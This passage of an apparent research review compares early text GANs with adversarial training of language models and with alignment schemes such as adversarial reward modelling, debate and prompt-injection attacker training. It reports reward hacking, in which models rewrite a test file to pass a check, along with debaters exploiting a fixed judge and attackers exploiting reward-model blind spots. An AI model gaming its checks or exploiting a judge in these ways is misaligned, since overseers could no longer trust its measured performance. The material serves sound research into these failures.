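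Text GANs lost to likelihood training at writing news sentences, a task where the training data supplied every word. The argument by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also concerns text that appears in full in the data. But likelihood training loses much of its advantage when the references leave out the reasoning.

The chemistry result supports this interpretation. Supervised fine-tuning scored 0.945 without any reasoning, while the best version of RAL scored 0.816, so the model evidently didn't need to write out its working. This was the only task where the reference answers were enough to learn from directly, and likelihood training did better on it, as it had against the early text GANs.

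A fairer baseline would let the model reason first and then reward it for giving the reference answer a high probability. Researchers have tried rewards based on a model's own probabilities, but Bou and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

The judge also had help on some tasks. For multiplication, its prompt described the references as exact products. For Countdown-Code, the prompt listed the rules for a valid solution, and the judge received only the expression and whether the model had altered the test file, so it had few superficial cues to rely on. The chemistry prompt only repeated the question, and RAL still did well there, so such hints can't explain all of the results.

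### What happened with a frozen judge

In the experiment closest to the original text GANs, an 8-billion-parameter generator got the same general instruction every time, to write a plausible research abstract. The reference texts were all biomedical, but the prompt didn't mention this, so the generator could learn the subject only from its rewards.

Bou and colleagues compared two judges. One was a 14-billion-parameter model that they trained together with the generator in the same run. The other was Claude Haiku 4.5, which they kept frozen. They gave the frozen judge a real abstract beside a generated one and asked it to pick the real one, specifying in the prompt that the real abstracts were biomedical.

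With the frozen judge, the reward rose steadily while the variety of the abstracts fell. By the end, 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a subject outside the target field. The two that the paper prints in full both describe a 28-day experiment on oysters with an average shell length of 57.2 millimetres. With the co-trained judge, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical by the end, and their variety fell at first but then returned to about its starting level.

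Theory predicts this mode collapse when a generator is trained against fixed scores. A judge that keeps learning can lower the score for oysters when they appear far too often.

But the comparison doesn't prove that freezing the judge caused the collapse, because the two judges also differed in other ways. The frozen judge was a different model that compared abstracts in pairs and gave all-or-nothing rewards, while the co-trained judge scored one abstract at a time on a continuous scale. A cleaner test would freeze a copy of the co-trained judge and leave everything else unchanged.

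### Grant abstracts

In the largest experiment, a 32-billion-parameter generator wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health research grants from their titles alone. The judge had 235 billion parameters. To evaluate the generator, Bou and colleagues showed five other language models, and people who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD, a real abstract and a generated one for the same title. The fooling rate is how often they mistook the real abstract for the generated one, so 50% means they were guessing.

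| Writer of the abstract | Language models fooled | Biomedical experts fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Generator before RAL | at most 4% | 44% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |
| Generator after RAL | 35% | 55% |

The experts could not reliably identify the RAL abstracts. But the same generator had already fooled them 44% of the time before the adversarial training, and the margin of error on the later figure is 9 percentage points, so the improvement might be chance. The change in the language models' verdicts is much larger and is stronger evidence of improvement. The commercial models are a weak baseline because they had only a prompt, while RAL had nearly 20,000 real abstracts to learn from.

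Training was still unsteady. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, as the generator found features that fooled it and the judge then learned to recognise them. The fooling rate also dropped suddenly several times, but always recovered. The judge's accuracy on abstracts from the replay buffer stayed high, which suggests that the generator could not keep succeeding by cycling through features that had fooled the judge before. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had found no benefit from training against past opponents, but their networks were far smaller.

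A generated abstract can fool most judges and still be inaccurate. One that fooled all five language models and most of the experts reports that a new kidney treatment worked better in mice than a leading experimental drug. The generator had only a title and no results. Real grant abstracts often describe preliminary findings, so a judge that rewards resemblance to them also rewards inventing such findings.

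### VARL: combining a discriminator with a correctness check

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a discriminator for qualities that an automatic check misses. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), multiplies two scores:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) · D

Here D is the discriminator's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations, which people wrote for most of the tasks. A correct answer gets more reward if it resembles the demonstrations, but a wrong answer gets none, however human it looks.

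The choice of D as the second factor matters. If the reward used log(D/(1 − D)) instead, a common choice in adversarial training, a correct answer with D = 0.2 would earn −1.39 while a wrong answer would still earn 0, so the generator would do better by being wrong. The square root of D/(1 − D) is never negative, but it has no upper limit. It is 1 at D = 0.5 and about 100 at D = 0.9999, so a single overconfident score could dominate a batch. MaliGAN's reward had the same problem.

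D itself always lies between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues show that if the discriminator is ideal, the average of D over the correct answers is

1/2 − Δ/4

where Δ, the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, measures how far the generator's distribution is from that of the demonstrations. It is 0 when they match and 2 when they don't overlap at all. The average reward is therefore highest when every answer is correct and the answers match the demonstrations.

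VARL uses stabilisers similar to RAL's. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps, and later skips updates when its accuracy on new answers is 80% or higher. Half of the generated examples it trains on come from recent answers and half from a random sample of all earlier ones. VARL excludes generated answers that fail the correctness check, because otherwise the discriminator could succeed just by spotting wrong answers.

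Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks:

- **Bug fixing.** A 7-billion-parameter model repaired faulty Python programs, with human repairs as the demonstrations. VARL raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone. But training on the tests alone produced a model that often rewrote whole programs, while VARL's changes were about as small as human ones.
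- **Stories.** The "correctness" score here was another language model's preference between the generated story and a human one. VARL raised the share of comparisons that the generated story won from 2% to 22%. Training on the preference alone did slightly better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.
- **A flawed check.** In their version of Countdown-Code, a model could pass by rewriting the test file instead of solving the problem. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Models trained on the flawed check alone hacked it more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. With VARL the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

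In the last experiment, hacking began to spread around step 30 and then almost disappeared. Damani and colleagues think that once hacking became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign of generated text. The same mechanism can counteract mode collapse. But it depends on hacking being uncommon in the demonstrations. Here 10% of them contained it, and if most had, penalising it would have done little to help the discriminator identify generated text.

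Discriminators also still rely on superficial cues. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator full stories, it relied heavily on their length. The generator's stories grew and shrank dramatically during training, and its reward was lower. The researchers solved this by having another model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and giving the discriminator only the summary. A strong pretrained discriminator therefore wasn't enough on its own, and the researchers had to choose which features it was given.

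### Does judge size explain the difference?

Damani and colleagues also trained models on the discriminator's score alone, which is essentially what RAL does. On bug fixing, these models learned to make small edits but didn't become more accurate, and on Countdown-Code their accuracy hardly improved. RAL's success on a similar version of Countdown-Code therefore needs an explanation.

The size of the judge is an obvious candidate explanation. VARL's discriminators were the same size as its generators, while RAL's best Countdown-Code result came from a judge about 19 times larger than the generator. When Bou and colleagues varied only the judge, larger judges did better on all three checkable tasks. Some of the smaller judges on Countdown-Code stopped helping or made the generator worse as training went on.

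But size can't be the whole explanation, because RAL also reached 0.718 on Countdown-Code with a judge no larger than the generator. Training time differed even more. VARL went through the data once, or about 120 updates and 120,000 generated answers on Countdown-Code. RAL's largest judge needed about 4,000 updates, or two million answers, to overtake the verifiable reward.

The judges also started with different knowledge. RAL's judge answered a written question that explained what a valid solution was. VARL's discriminator had a new output layer that first had to learn what "real" meant, and it saw both program files in full instead of a single expression. Bug fixes are also harder to judge, because the judge has to tell whether a program works only by reading it, while the size of an edit is easy to see. Training VARL's discriminator-only version for thousands of updates, with judges of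 several sizes, would help separate these causes.

### Related systems

Adversarial training of pretrained models predates the current reasoning models. TextGAIL (2021) had much the same structure as RAL but used smaller language models. Bou and colleagues point out that it was tested on the quality and variety of its text, not on whether a learned reward could lead to exact answers. TextGAIL also trained its generator directly on the reference texts, so applying it to a reasoning model would require examples of the reasoning.

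Two systems from 2025 are closer to RAL. GAD trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher, with a discriminator that tries to tell their answers apart. It needs only the teacher's text, not its next-token probabilities, so it can be used to copy models available only as a service. RARO uses one model as both generator and critic. The critic compares a generated answer with a reference and picks one or declares a tie. Like RAL, RARO learns without a correctness check, but its reported accuracy was lower than that of training with one. Its critic can't be larger than its generator, which may have limited its accuracy, though RARO also calculates rewards differently from RAL.

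*Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) introduced SGALM, which also uses a single model as both generator and discriminator. Given four real examples, the model writes a new one, such as a maths problem with its solution. It then gives the probability that an example is "Real" rather than "Fake". With a 3-billion-parameter model, SGALM scored 72.7% on school maths problems, against 68.6% for supervised fine-tuning. Its leads on science questions (53.0% against 51.4%) and short programs (75.1% against 71.6%) were less certain, given the margins of error.

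The discriminator overpowered the generator after one round of training. Before training, it scored both real and generated examples at about 0.99. After one round, real examples averaged above 0.9 and generated ones below 0.2. It scored unseen real examples just as highly, so it hadn't simply memorised the ones it was trained on. The generator kept improving because Wu and colleagues standardised the rewards within each batch, which let it learn from the differences between low scores. Their result suggests that a generator can still learn from an overpowering discriminator if the discriminator ranks the samples usefully.

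But much of SGALM's improvement didn't require an adversary. A version that never trained the discriminator scored 70.6% on maths and 52.6% on science, achieving more than half of the full gain on maths and most of it on science. Wu and colleagues also report no mode collapse, although 28% of the generated maths problems began with a bakery. The untrained model showed a similar pattern, so adversarial training probably didn't cause it.

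### Which explanation fits best?

The new results are hard to reconcile with the view that the adversarial objective is useless for text. RAL uses the same reward as SeqGAN, so a better reward can't explain its success. The results don't contradict the weaker claim by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues that likelihood training is a more efficient way to reach the same goal when the data show everything a model needs to write, and the chemistry result fits that claim. On stories, which involved no hidden reasoning, a discriminator alone improved slightly on supervised fine-tuning, which often produced stories stuck in repetitive loops. Text GANs were supposed to fix this kind of compounding error.

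The evidence favours the scale explanation, but suggests that pretraining matters more than size itself. A pretrained generator produces enough good answers to learn from, and a pretrained judge can recognise more than superficial flaws. Scialom and colleagues had already obtained small gains over likelihood training with a pretrained model of only 60 million parameters, once they sampled cautiously. The best direct evidence for scale is the effect of judge size in RAL, because Bou and colleagues changed little else. However, they did not compare generators of different sizes on the same task.

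Better optimisation probably helped too. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, which removes much of the noise caused by differences in prompt difficulty. Standardised rewards kept SGALM's training going after its discriminator began to outperform its generator. Neither RAL nor VARL includes a run with SeqGAN's simpler policy gradient or applies the modern methods to a small network without pretraining, so their results can't separate the contribution of pretraining from that of reinforcement learning.

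The tasks are also easier for adversarial training than the old ones. A multiplication answer is a single number, which leaves little room for the stylistic cues that once made generated text easy to detect. When a question has only one right answer, matching the reference also means being correct. Most of the tasks also supply a different prompt each time, so the generator has to vary its output somewhat. SeqGAN and its successors had to produce varied sentences without any prompt, and only the research abstracts tested this ability in the RAL and VARL experiments.

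Sampling temperature may also have affected the open-ended comparisons. Bou and colleagues sampled from their fine-tuned grant writer at a temperature of 1, the setting at which likelihood-trained models had looked worse than the early text GANs. Neither they nor Damani and colleagues report results at other temperatures, so some of the advantage over supervised fine-tuning on abstracts and stories could disappear when the temperature is varied, as the early text GANs' advantage did.

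## Which of the failures should carry over to adversarial alignment schemes?

Sparse rewards, overpowering and mode collapse should all carry over, but not equally to every scheme. Discrete sampling should matter much less than it did for text GANs, because the players now start out as capable language models. Unlike text GANs, some schemes rely on a fixed judge, so the players can keep exploiting any blind spot it has.

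### How the games differ

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a language model to attack a reward model. The attacker writes answers that the target reward model scores highly but a second reward model scores poorly. The researchers then train a new reward model to rank these answers below ordinary ones, and repeat the attack.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) trains an attacker to plant malicious instructions in the emails, web pages and files that a target model reads, an attack known as prompt injection. The target earns reward both for resisting the attack and for finishing its original task.

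*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in two roles. As "Alice" it solves a maths problem, and as "Bob" it criticises the solution. A weaker, frozen model then votes on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share.

| | Text GAN | Adversarial reward modelling | Attacker versus target | Debate |
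|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns | Generator and discriminator | Attacking model and reward model | Attacker and target | Debaters, but not the judge |
| Source of the reward | Discriminator's score | Disagreement between two reward models | A program or a grader model | Judge's verdict |
| Link to the truth | Known labels, "real" or "generated" | Assumption that ordinary answers are better than attacks | The check, if it is accurate | Judge's ability, with help from the debaters |
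| Ability at the start | Low, even after likelihood training | High | High | High, with a weaker judge |
| Player kept | Generator | Reward model | Target, and the attacker for testing | Debater |
| Success | Output matches human text | Only good answers score highly | Attacks fail and ordinary tasks still succeed | The true answer wins |

The most important difference between text GANs and adversarial alignment schemes is how reliable the labels are. A GAN discriminator's training labels are always right, because researchers know which texts they took from the data. Nobody has equally reliable labels for whether an answer is helpful or an argument is honest.

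Whether a failure carries over also depends on which player researchers want to keep. A discriminator that overpowers the generator ruins a text GAN because the generator is the useful product. In attack training, the useful product is the target, which is supposed to become too strong for the attacker. A falling attack success rate may therefore mean that the target is robust, or only that the attacker has stopped learning.

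### Discrete sampling should cost compute

Players in all three schemes sample words and receive a score, so they need policy gradients, as SeqGAN did. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that the noise in these gradients is not a practical concern when fine-tuning a pretrained language model. Given a prompt, such a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, even though its vocabulary is large.

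In the policy gradient, when the model samples a word with probability p, the gradient for that word's score is proportional to 1 − p. A word chosen with probability 0.99 therefore adds much less noise than one picked almost at random from thousands. Most words in a fluent argument are fairly predictable, so the reward mainly affects the few words where the model has a real choice.

Policy gradients should therefore be able to train capable players, at the price of many samples, as they did for Bou and colleagues.

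### Sparse rewards should return in one-sided games

A pretrained attacker usually writes fluent text, but it can still lose to a strong opponent. If it loses every attempt, all its fluent attacks get the same reward.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how much a model can learn from a group of attempts at one prompt. Suppose each of G attempts wins with probability p, independently of the others, and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The group is "silent", meaning that every attempt earns the same reward, with probability

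p^G + (1 − p)^G

A silent group produces no update from the rewards. If k attempts win and the rest lose, the GRPO update is the average gradient of the winning attempts minus that of the losing ones, multiplied by

σ = √(k(G − k))/G

With eight attempts, σ is 0.5 for four wins and 0.33 for one. A single win is therefore quite informative, and most of the loss comes from silent groups. The table averages σ over all groups, including silent ones.

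| Chance of winning each attempt | Groups of eight with both a win and a loss | Average σ, relative to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 45% |
| 5% | 34% | 25% |
| 1% | 8% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

At a 1% success rate, the attacker learns nothing from 92% of the groups. Larger groups help, but a group needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of including at least one success. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a "dead zone" in which the chance of success is zero and no amount of sampling helps.

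Silent groups are common even in ordinary training. Using recorded success rates for about 216,000 maths problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that 59% of steps in a real training run on maths problems produced silent groups, with the share rising from 54% early on to 62% near the end. Reasoning models can still learn when many prompts produce silent groups. But a maths dataset usually contains some problems of suitable difficulty, whereas a stronger opponent can make every prompt harder at once.

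The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so a player that wins 99% of the time learns as little as one that loses 99% of the time. If both players learn only from wins and losses, a one-sided game should stall both of them. A GAN discriminator can keep learning from labelled examples after the generator has stopped improving. Adversarial reward modelling is closer to a GAN here, because the reward model learns from labelled pairs.

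Some of the systems have features that should reduce the problem. GPT-Red can test attacks on the target before submitting one. If each test has an independent 1% chance of success, twenty tests raise the chance of finding a working attack to 18%. If that attack works again when submitted, the share of useful groups rises from 8% to 80%. The target also gets a separate reward for finishing its task, so it can still learn when every attack fails.

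Kenton and colleagues average eight votes from the judge, so Alice can earn partial credit for a solution that most votes reject. But small differences in reward may be noise. Suppose each vote has a 1% chance of favouring Alice whatever she writes. A group of eight solutions receives 64 votes, so 47% of groups would contain at least one of these stray votes. If a group contained only one, GRPO's rescaling would give the solution that received it the same advantage as if it had won outright and the other seven had lost.

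### Overpowering should depend on the roles

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) warns that a debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent can't refute. The paper suggests using the same weights for both debaters. This gives them equal knowledge, but speaking first or last may still be an advantage. The paper compares this to Go, where the second player receives extra points to make up for moving second.

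The roles in Kenton and colleagues' game differ more. Alice has to solve the problem, while Bob only has to persuade the judge that she failed. If the judge is easily impressed by criticism, Bob could win nearly every time, even against correct solutions. If the judge is accurate and Alice nearly always solves the problem, Bob should nearly always lose. So the win rate alone doesn't show whether a debate is working.

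In adversarial reward modelling, the reward model may overpower the attacker by learning a shortcut. It could recognise the attacker's style and reject its answers without getting better at judging quality, much as early discriminators rejected text on superficial cues. It would then defeat the attacker it trained against but remain vulnerable to one with a different style.

A small handicap for the stronger player may help in all three schemes. Bou and colleagues' update gate, for example, pauses updates to a judge that has become too accurate. But a handicap can also limit what a player learns, which matters if researchers plan to keep that player.

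### Collapse should matter most for attackers

A GAN discriminator penalises repetition even if every example is excellent, but an attack game gives a successful attack the same reward however often the attacker has already used it.

Suppose an attacker knows three methods that work 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. Its best policy against a fixed target is to use only the 30% method. If the target learns to resist that method, the attacker should switch to the 20% one. If the target then forgets its old defence, the attacker can switch back to the first method, which would be cycling.

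Even a target that resists every attack doesn't create pressure for variety, because every attack earns zero reward. Variety therefore has to come from elsewhere in the design. Wallace and colleagues make variety an explicit goal and train GPT-Red against many targets with different weaknesses.

An attacker that produces only a few kinds of attack does the most harm when researchers rely on it to find everything that could go wrong. The same applies to attacks on reward models, where any error the attacker misses goes uncorrected. Debate needs less variety, since a debater can do its job by giving the same sound argument for the same answer every time.

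Cycling could still affect debate. Irving and colleagues describe a case in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against a pool of past opponents may prevent this, though Irving and colleagues note that the later Go programs did not use one.

### A fixed judge adds a new failure

A frozen judge keeps making the same mistake because, unlike a discriminator, it can't be retrained between rounds to recognise the outputs that fooled it.

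An opponent may not fix this, because it can learn the trick too. Suppose a judge picks the correct side 80% of the time when both debaters argue plainly, but a confident, irrelevant appeal beats a plain argument 90% of the time, whichever side uses it. The incorrect side can raise its win rate from 20% to 90% by using the appeal, and the correct side can then recover to 50% by using it too. Rewarding both debaters for winning has then reduced the judge's accuracy from 80% to chance.

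This failure could be hard to notice because the debaters win equally often and may still discuss many different topics. Researchers would have to compare the verdicts with the truth to find it.

The result changes if the opponent can expose the appeal. If exposing it cuts its success rate from 90% to 10%, neither debater gains by using it. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on a similar claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Debate before a fixed judge also requires that exposing a trick be easier than winning with one.

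The obvious remedy, updating the judge, requires someone to know which verdicts were wrong. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed in their image experiment because training it alongside the debaters would have assumed knowledge of the truth. They also considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but without an independent definition of honesty, the two could cooperate on a consistent lie.

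Similar blind spots can arise without a debate. A grader model may misclassify a harmless reply as a successful attack. In Bukharin and colleagues' method, a bad answer that both reward models score highly gets the same kind of scores as a good one, so the attacker gets little reward for writing it. An answer that the second reward model wrongly scores low can end up in the training data as a bad example.

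### Is Go a better precedent?

Irving and colleagues base their optimism on Go as well as GANs. They describe AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started with random play and reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi within 24 hours.

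AlphaZero avoided most of the problems of text GANs. One network played both sides, so neither side could become much stronger than the other. The rules identified the winner correctly in every game. Besides learning from wins and losses, the network learned to match move probabilities from a search through possible continuations before each move. This gave it a target at every move, much as likelihood training gives a language model a target at every word. Debaters that learn only from a final verdict have no target for each step of their argument.

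If Go is the right comparison, players should improve steadily even from a weak start and shouldn't need a pool of old opponents. This is most plausible where a program can check the winner.

But a correct judge and superhuman play don't guarantee robustness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games. The adversary won by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well.

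Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final version could usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, so it hadn't forgotten its old defences. Yet a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, won 81% of games against it when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because playing an identical opponent may discourage exploration. These results also suggest that a player can learn to beat the opponents it trained against and still lose to a new one.

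### Image classifiers and robustness

Attack training also resembles a method for making image classifiers resist tiny, deliberate changes to their inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express it as

min_θ E[max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is a change to the image within a fixed limit. The inner step searches for the change that most increases the classifier's loss L. The outer step adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to reduce that loss.

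The attacker here is a calculation, not a trained network, so it has no learned skills to forget. It uses the classifier's gradient to find a harmful change to the image, so it doesn't need to succeed by chance before it can make progress. The change is too small to turn a cat into a dog, so the correct label stays the same. Mądry and colleagues found that the attack reached similar losses from many random starting points, and that a classifier needed to be much larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

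This precedent predicts stable training and real but incomplete protection, with somewhat worse performance on ordinary inputs. Mądry and colleagues' classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was 46% accurate under their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 later models. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 is 75% accurate under a standard set of attacks. Without an attack, it is 93.6% accurate, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. A language model might similarly become worse at ordinary tasks by refusing harmless requests or ignoring legitimate instructions.

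Attacks on language models are harder to define because a new prompt can change what the right response is, and no small numerical limit covers every malicious email. The comparison fits best when a program can check the outcome, such as whether the target revealed a secret number.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and the player kept

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from a demonstrator's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), Finn, Christiano and colleagues prove that a version of this method is equivalent to a GAN with a special discriminator. The equivalence requires a generator whose probability q(x) for each output is known, as it is for a language model.

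The method gives each example x a learned cost c(x) and assumes that demonstrators choose low-cost examples more often:

p(x) = exp(−c(x))/Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The discriminator uses this formula and the known q(x) to calculate D = p/(p + q). If the generator's reward is log D − log(1 − D), it equals

log p(x) − log q(x) = −c(x) − log Z − log q(x)

The generator's average reward is higher when it produces low-cost examples and when it keeps its output varied, because the average of −log q(x) is the generator's entropy.

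This matters for adversarial reward modelling, where the scorer is the part we want to keep. An ordinary discriminator is useless for scoring once the generator matches the data, because it gives everything a score of 0.5. Suppose two answers make up 2% and 0.1% of the data, and the generator produces each at the same rate as the data. The special discriminator also outputs 0.5 for both, but its learned costs for them still differ by log 20, or about 3.0. The special discriminator's best cost function doesn't depend on the generator, which Finn and colleagues thought might make training more stable.

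Inverse reinforcement learning therefore predicts that a reward model can remain useful after its opponent improves. But the proof doesn't cover Bukharin and colleagues' reward model, because that model learns from pairs of answers and doesn't use the attacker's probabilities. Even where the proof applies, the recovered reward ranks answers by how common they are among the demonstrations, so a common mistake can score higher than a rare insight.

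### Predictions

The mechanisms behind the text GAN failures lead to these predictions for the alignment schemes:

1. Policy gradients will train pretrained players successfully when the game is balanced and the reward is accurate. Failure under those conditions would mean that discrete sampling is still a serious obstacle.
2. Learning will slow for both players when either one's win rate approaches zero, unless they have another source of reward. Restoring the balance should restart it.
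3. Games between unequal roles will become one-sided unless designers adjust the rules, even if both players share the same weights. Go's self-play suggests that shared weights should be enough.
4. Attackers that earn reward only for success will settle on a few methods. Varied targets or a direct reward for variety should help more than extra training against one target.
5. With a fixed, fallible judge, rewards will eventually rise while true performance stalls or falls. An opponent will delay this only if it can expose tricks more easily than it can use them.
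6. Where a program checks the result, training will give lasting protection against familiar attacks, as it did for image classifiers and KataGo. Newly trained attackers will still find weaknesses.
7. A reward model that has defeated its attacker will not necessarily be a better judge of quality. Inverse reinforcement learning gives more reason for optimism, but only if the reward model learns a score that doesn't depend on its current opponent.

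## Does adversarial reward modelling show the same failures?

Adversarial reward modelling has mostly avoided the failures of text GANs, although few researchers have measured those failures directly. Pretrained attackers easily find errors in reward models, and in one study a reward model retrained on those errors withstood two to three times as much reinforcement learning. Mode collapse still appears when a language model trains against a fixed reward model. The most serious limit is that an attacker finds only the errors that its test for errors can detect. Text GANs did not have this problem because their labels were always correct.

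### What goes wrong with a fixed reward model

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model, the policy, to write answers that score highly. The scores are most reliable for answers like those in the training pairs, but the policy's answers become less like them as it learns.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the harm from optimizing a policy too far against a learned reward model. Human labels are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. When a policy trained against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

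If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the original one, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors overtake them. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A penalty for moving away from the original policy did not raise the gold score at any given distance, so it acted only as early stopping.

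Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels. If α and β stay the same in every round, splitting a distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. They warned that the formula must fail when k is large enough.

More labels of the ordinary kind help slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the true gain from M comparisons is at most

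σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of log M, and going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises that by only 22%. But the proof assumes that researchers choose the comparisons without any information about which answers are good. Adversarial training drops this assumption, because it looks for comparisons that the current reward model gets wrong.

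Over-optimisation still affects recent models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 updates against a fixed reward model on each of two tasks. In counselling, the policy's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while the reward kept rising. By then, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. In creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

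This is the same mode collapse that occurs with a frozen discriminator, and that RAL's frozen judge produced.

### Finding errors without new labels

Bukharin and colleagues search for a reward model's errors with reinforcement learning. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model R_1 and a second reward model R_2. The attacker starts as an ordinary language model, and its reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

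R_1(x, y) − λR_2(x, y), if R_1(x, y) > T(x)
R_1(x, y) − C, otherwise

The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the original model's answers to that prompt. The constant C makes any answer below the threshold earn less than any answer above it. The attacker therefore has to score above the threshold first and then get the lowest possible score from the second model. The weight λ was between 8 and 12, so the second model's score mattered most.

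In a test with a gold reward model, 93% of attacks scored above average with the target and far below average with the gold model. When both reward models had equal weight, the success rate fell to 16%, probably because two models can both give an answer a high score and differ only in how high. Without the threshold, no attack succeeded. The attacker could then earn reward for answers that both models scored low.

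Bukharin and colleagues keep an attack only if the two models' disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. They had found that smaller disagreements are only weakly related to quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary answers, but −0.70 among the attacker's answers.

Each surviving attack becomes the worse answer in a new training pair. The better answer comes from the original model and has an above-average score, so nobody has to label the pair. Four people compared ordinary answers with the attacks on three leading reward models. They agreed that the attack was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One of these reward models gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

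Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, so they stopped.

### Does the retrained reward model hold up better?

A policy trained against the new reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model. In the test with a gold reward model, its best score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

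Adversarial training made the reward model safer to train against but barely improved its accuracy on ordinary answers. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, its accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found a sharper version of this result. They studied reward models alongside two kinds of search model, all of which give a text a score. Their attacks are fixed procedures that introduce typing errors, swap words or insert irrelevant sentences. In training, they alter each text once and add a penalty if the altered version x′ scores higher than the original x:

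max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

They also shift each token's numerical representation in the direction that most increases the loss, as Mądry and colleagues did with pixels. Their strongest reward models combined several of these methods.

Before combined training, repeated typing errors and similar small edits let rejected answers outscore preferred ones in 93% of attacks. After combined training at medium strength, the rate was 63%, and the average number of edits needed rose from 98 to 276. Inserted sentences almost never raised the score any more. Swapping in plausible words still succeeded 97% of the time but took more edits.

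Tamber and colleagues then used these reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss than an ordinary one when predicting human preferences on held-out pairs. But with another language model as the judge, the policy trained against it won 46.5% of comparisons and lost 42.5% when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was weak. With a stronger penalty, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%. The rest were ties.

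The preferred policies had also moved less from their starting point, but less optimising alone does not seem to explain why they were preferred. With the ordinary reward model, the stronger penalty also reduced movement, but the policy's win rate against the original model fell from 55.5% to 52.5%.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, but Tamber and colleagues' result is a counterexample. Held-out pairs contain ordinary answers, while training pushes a policy towards unusual ones. Tamber and colleagues relied on one language model's verdicts, however, and did not measure how long each policy could train before its quality fell.

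### Training both players together

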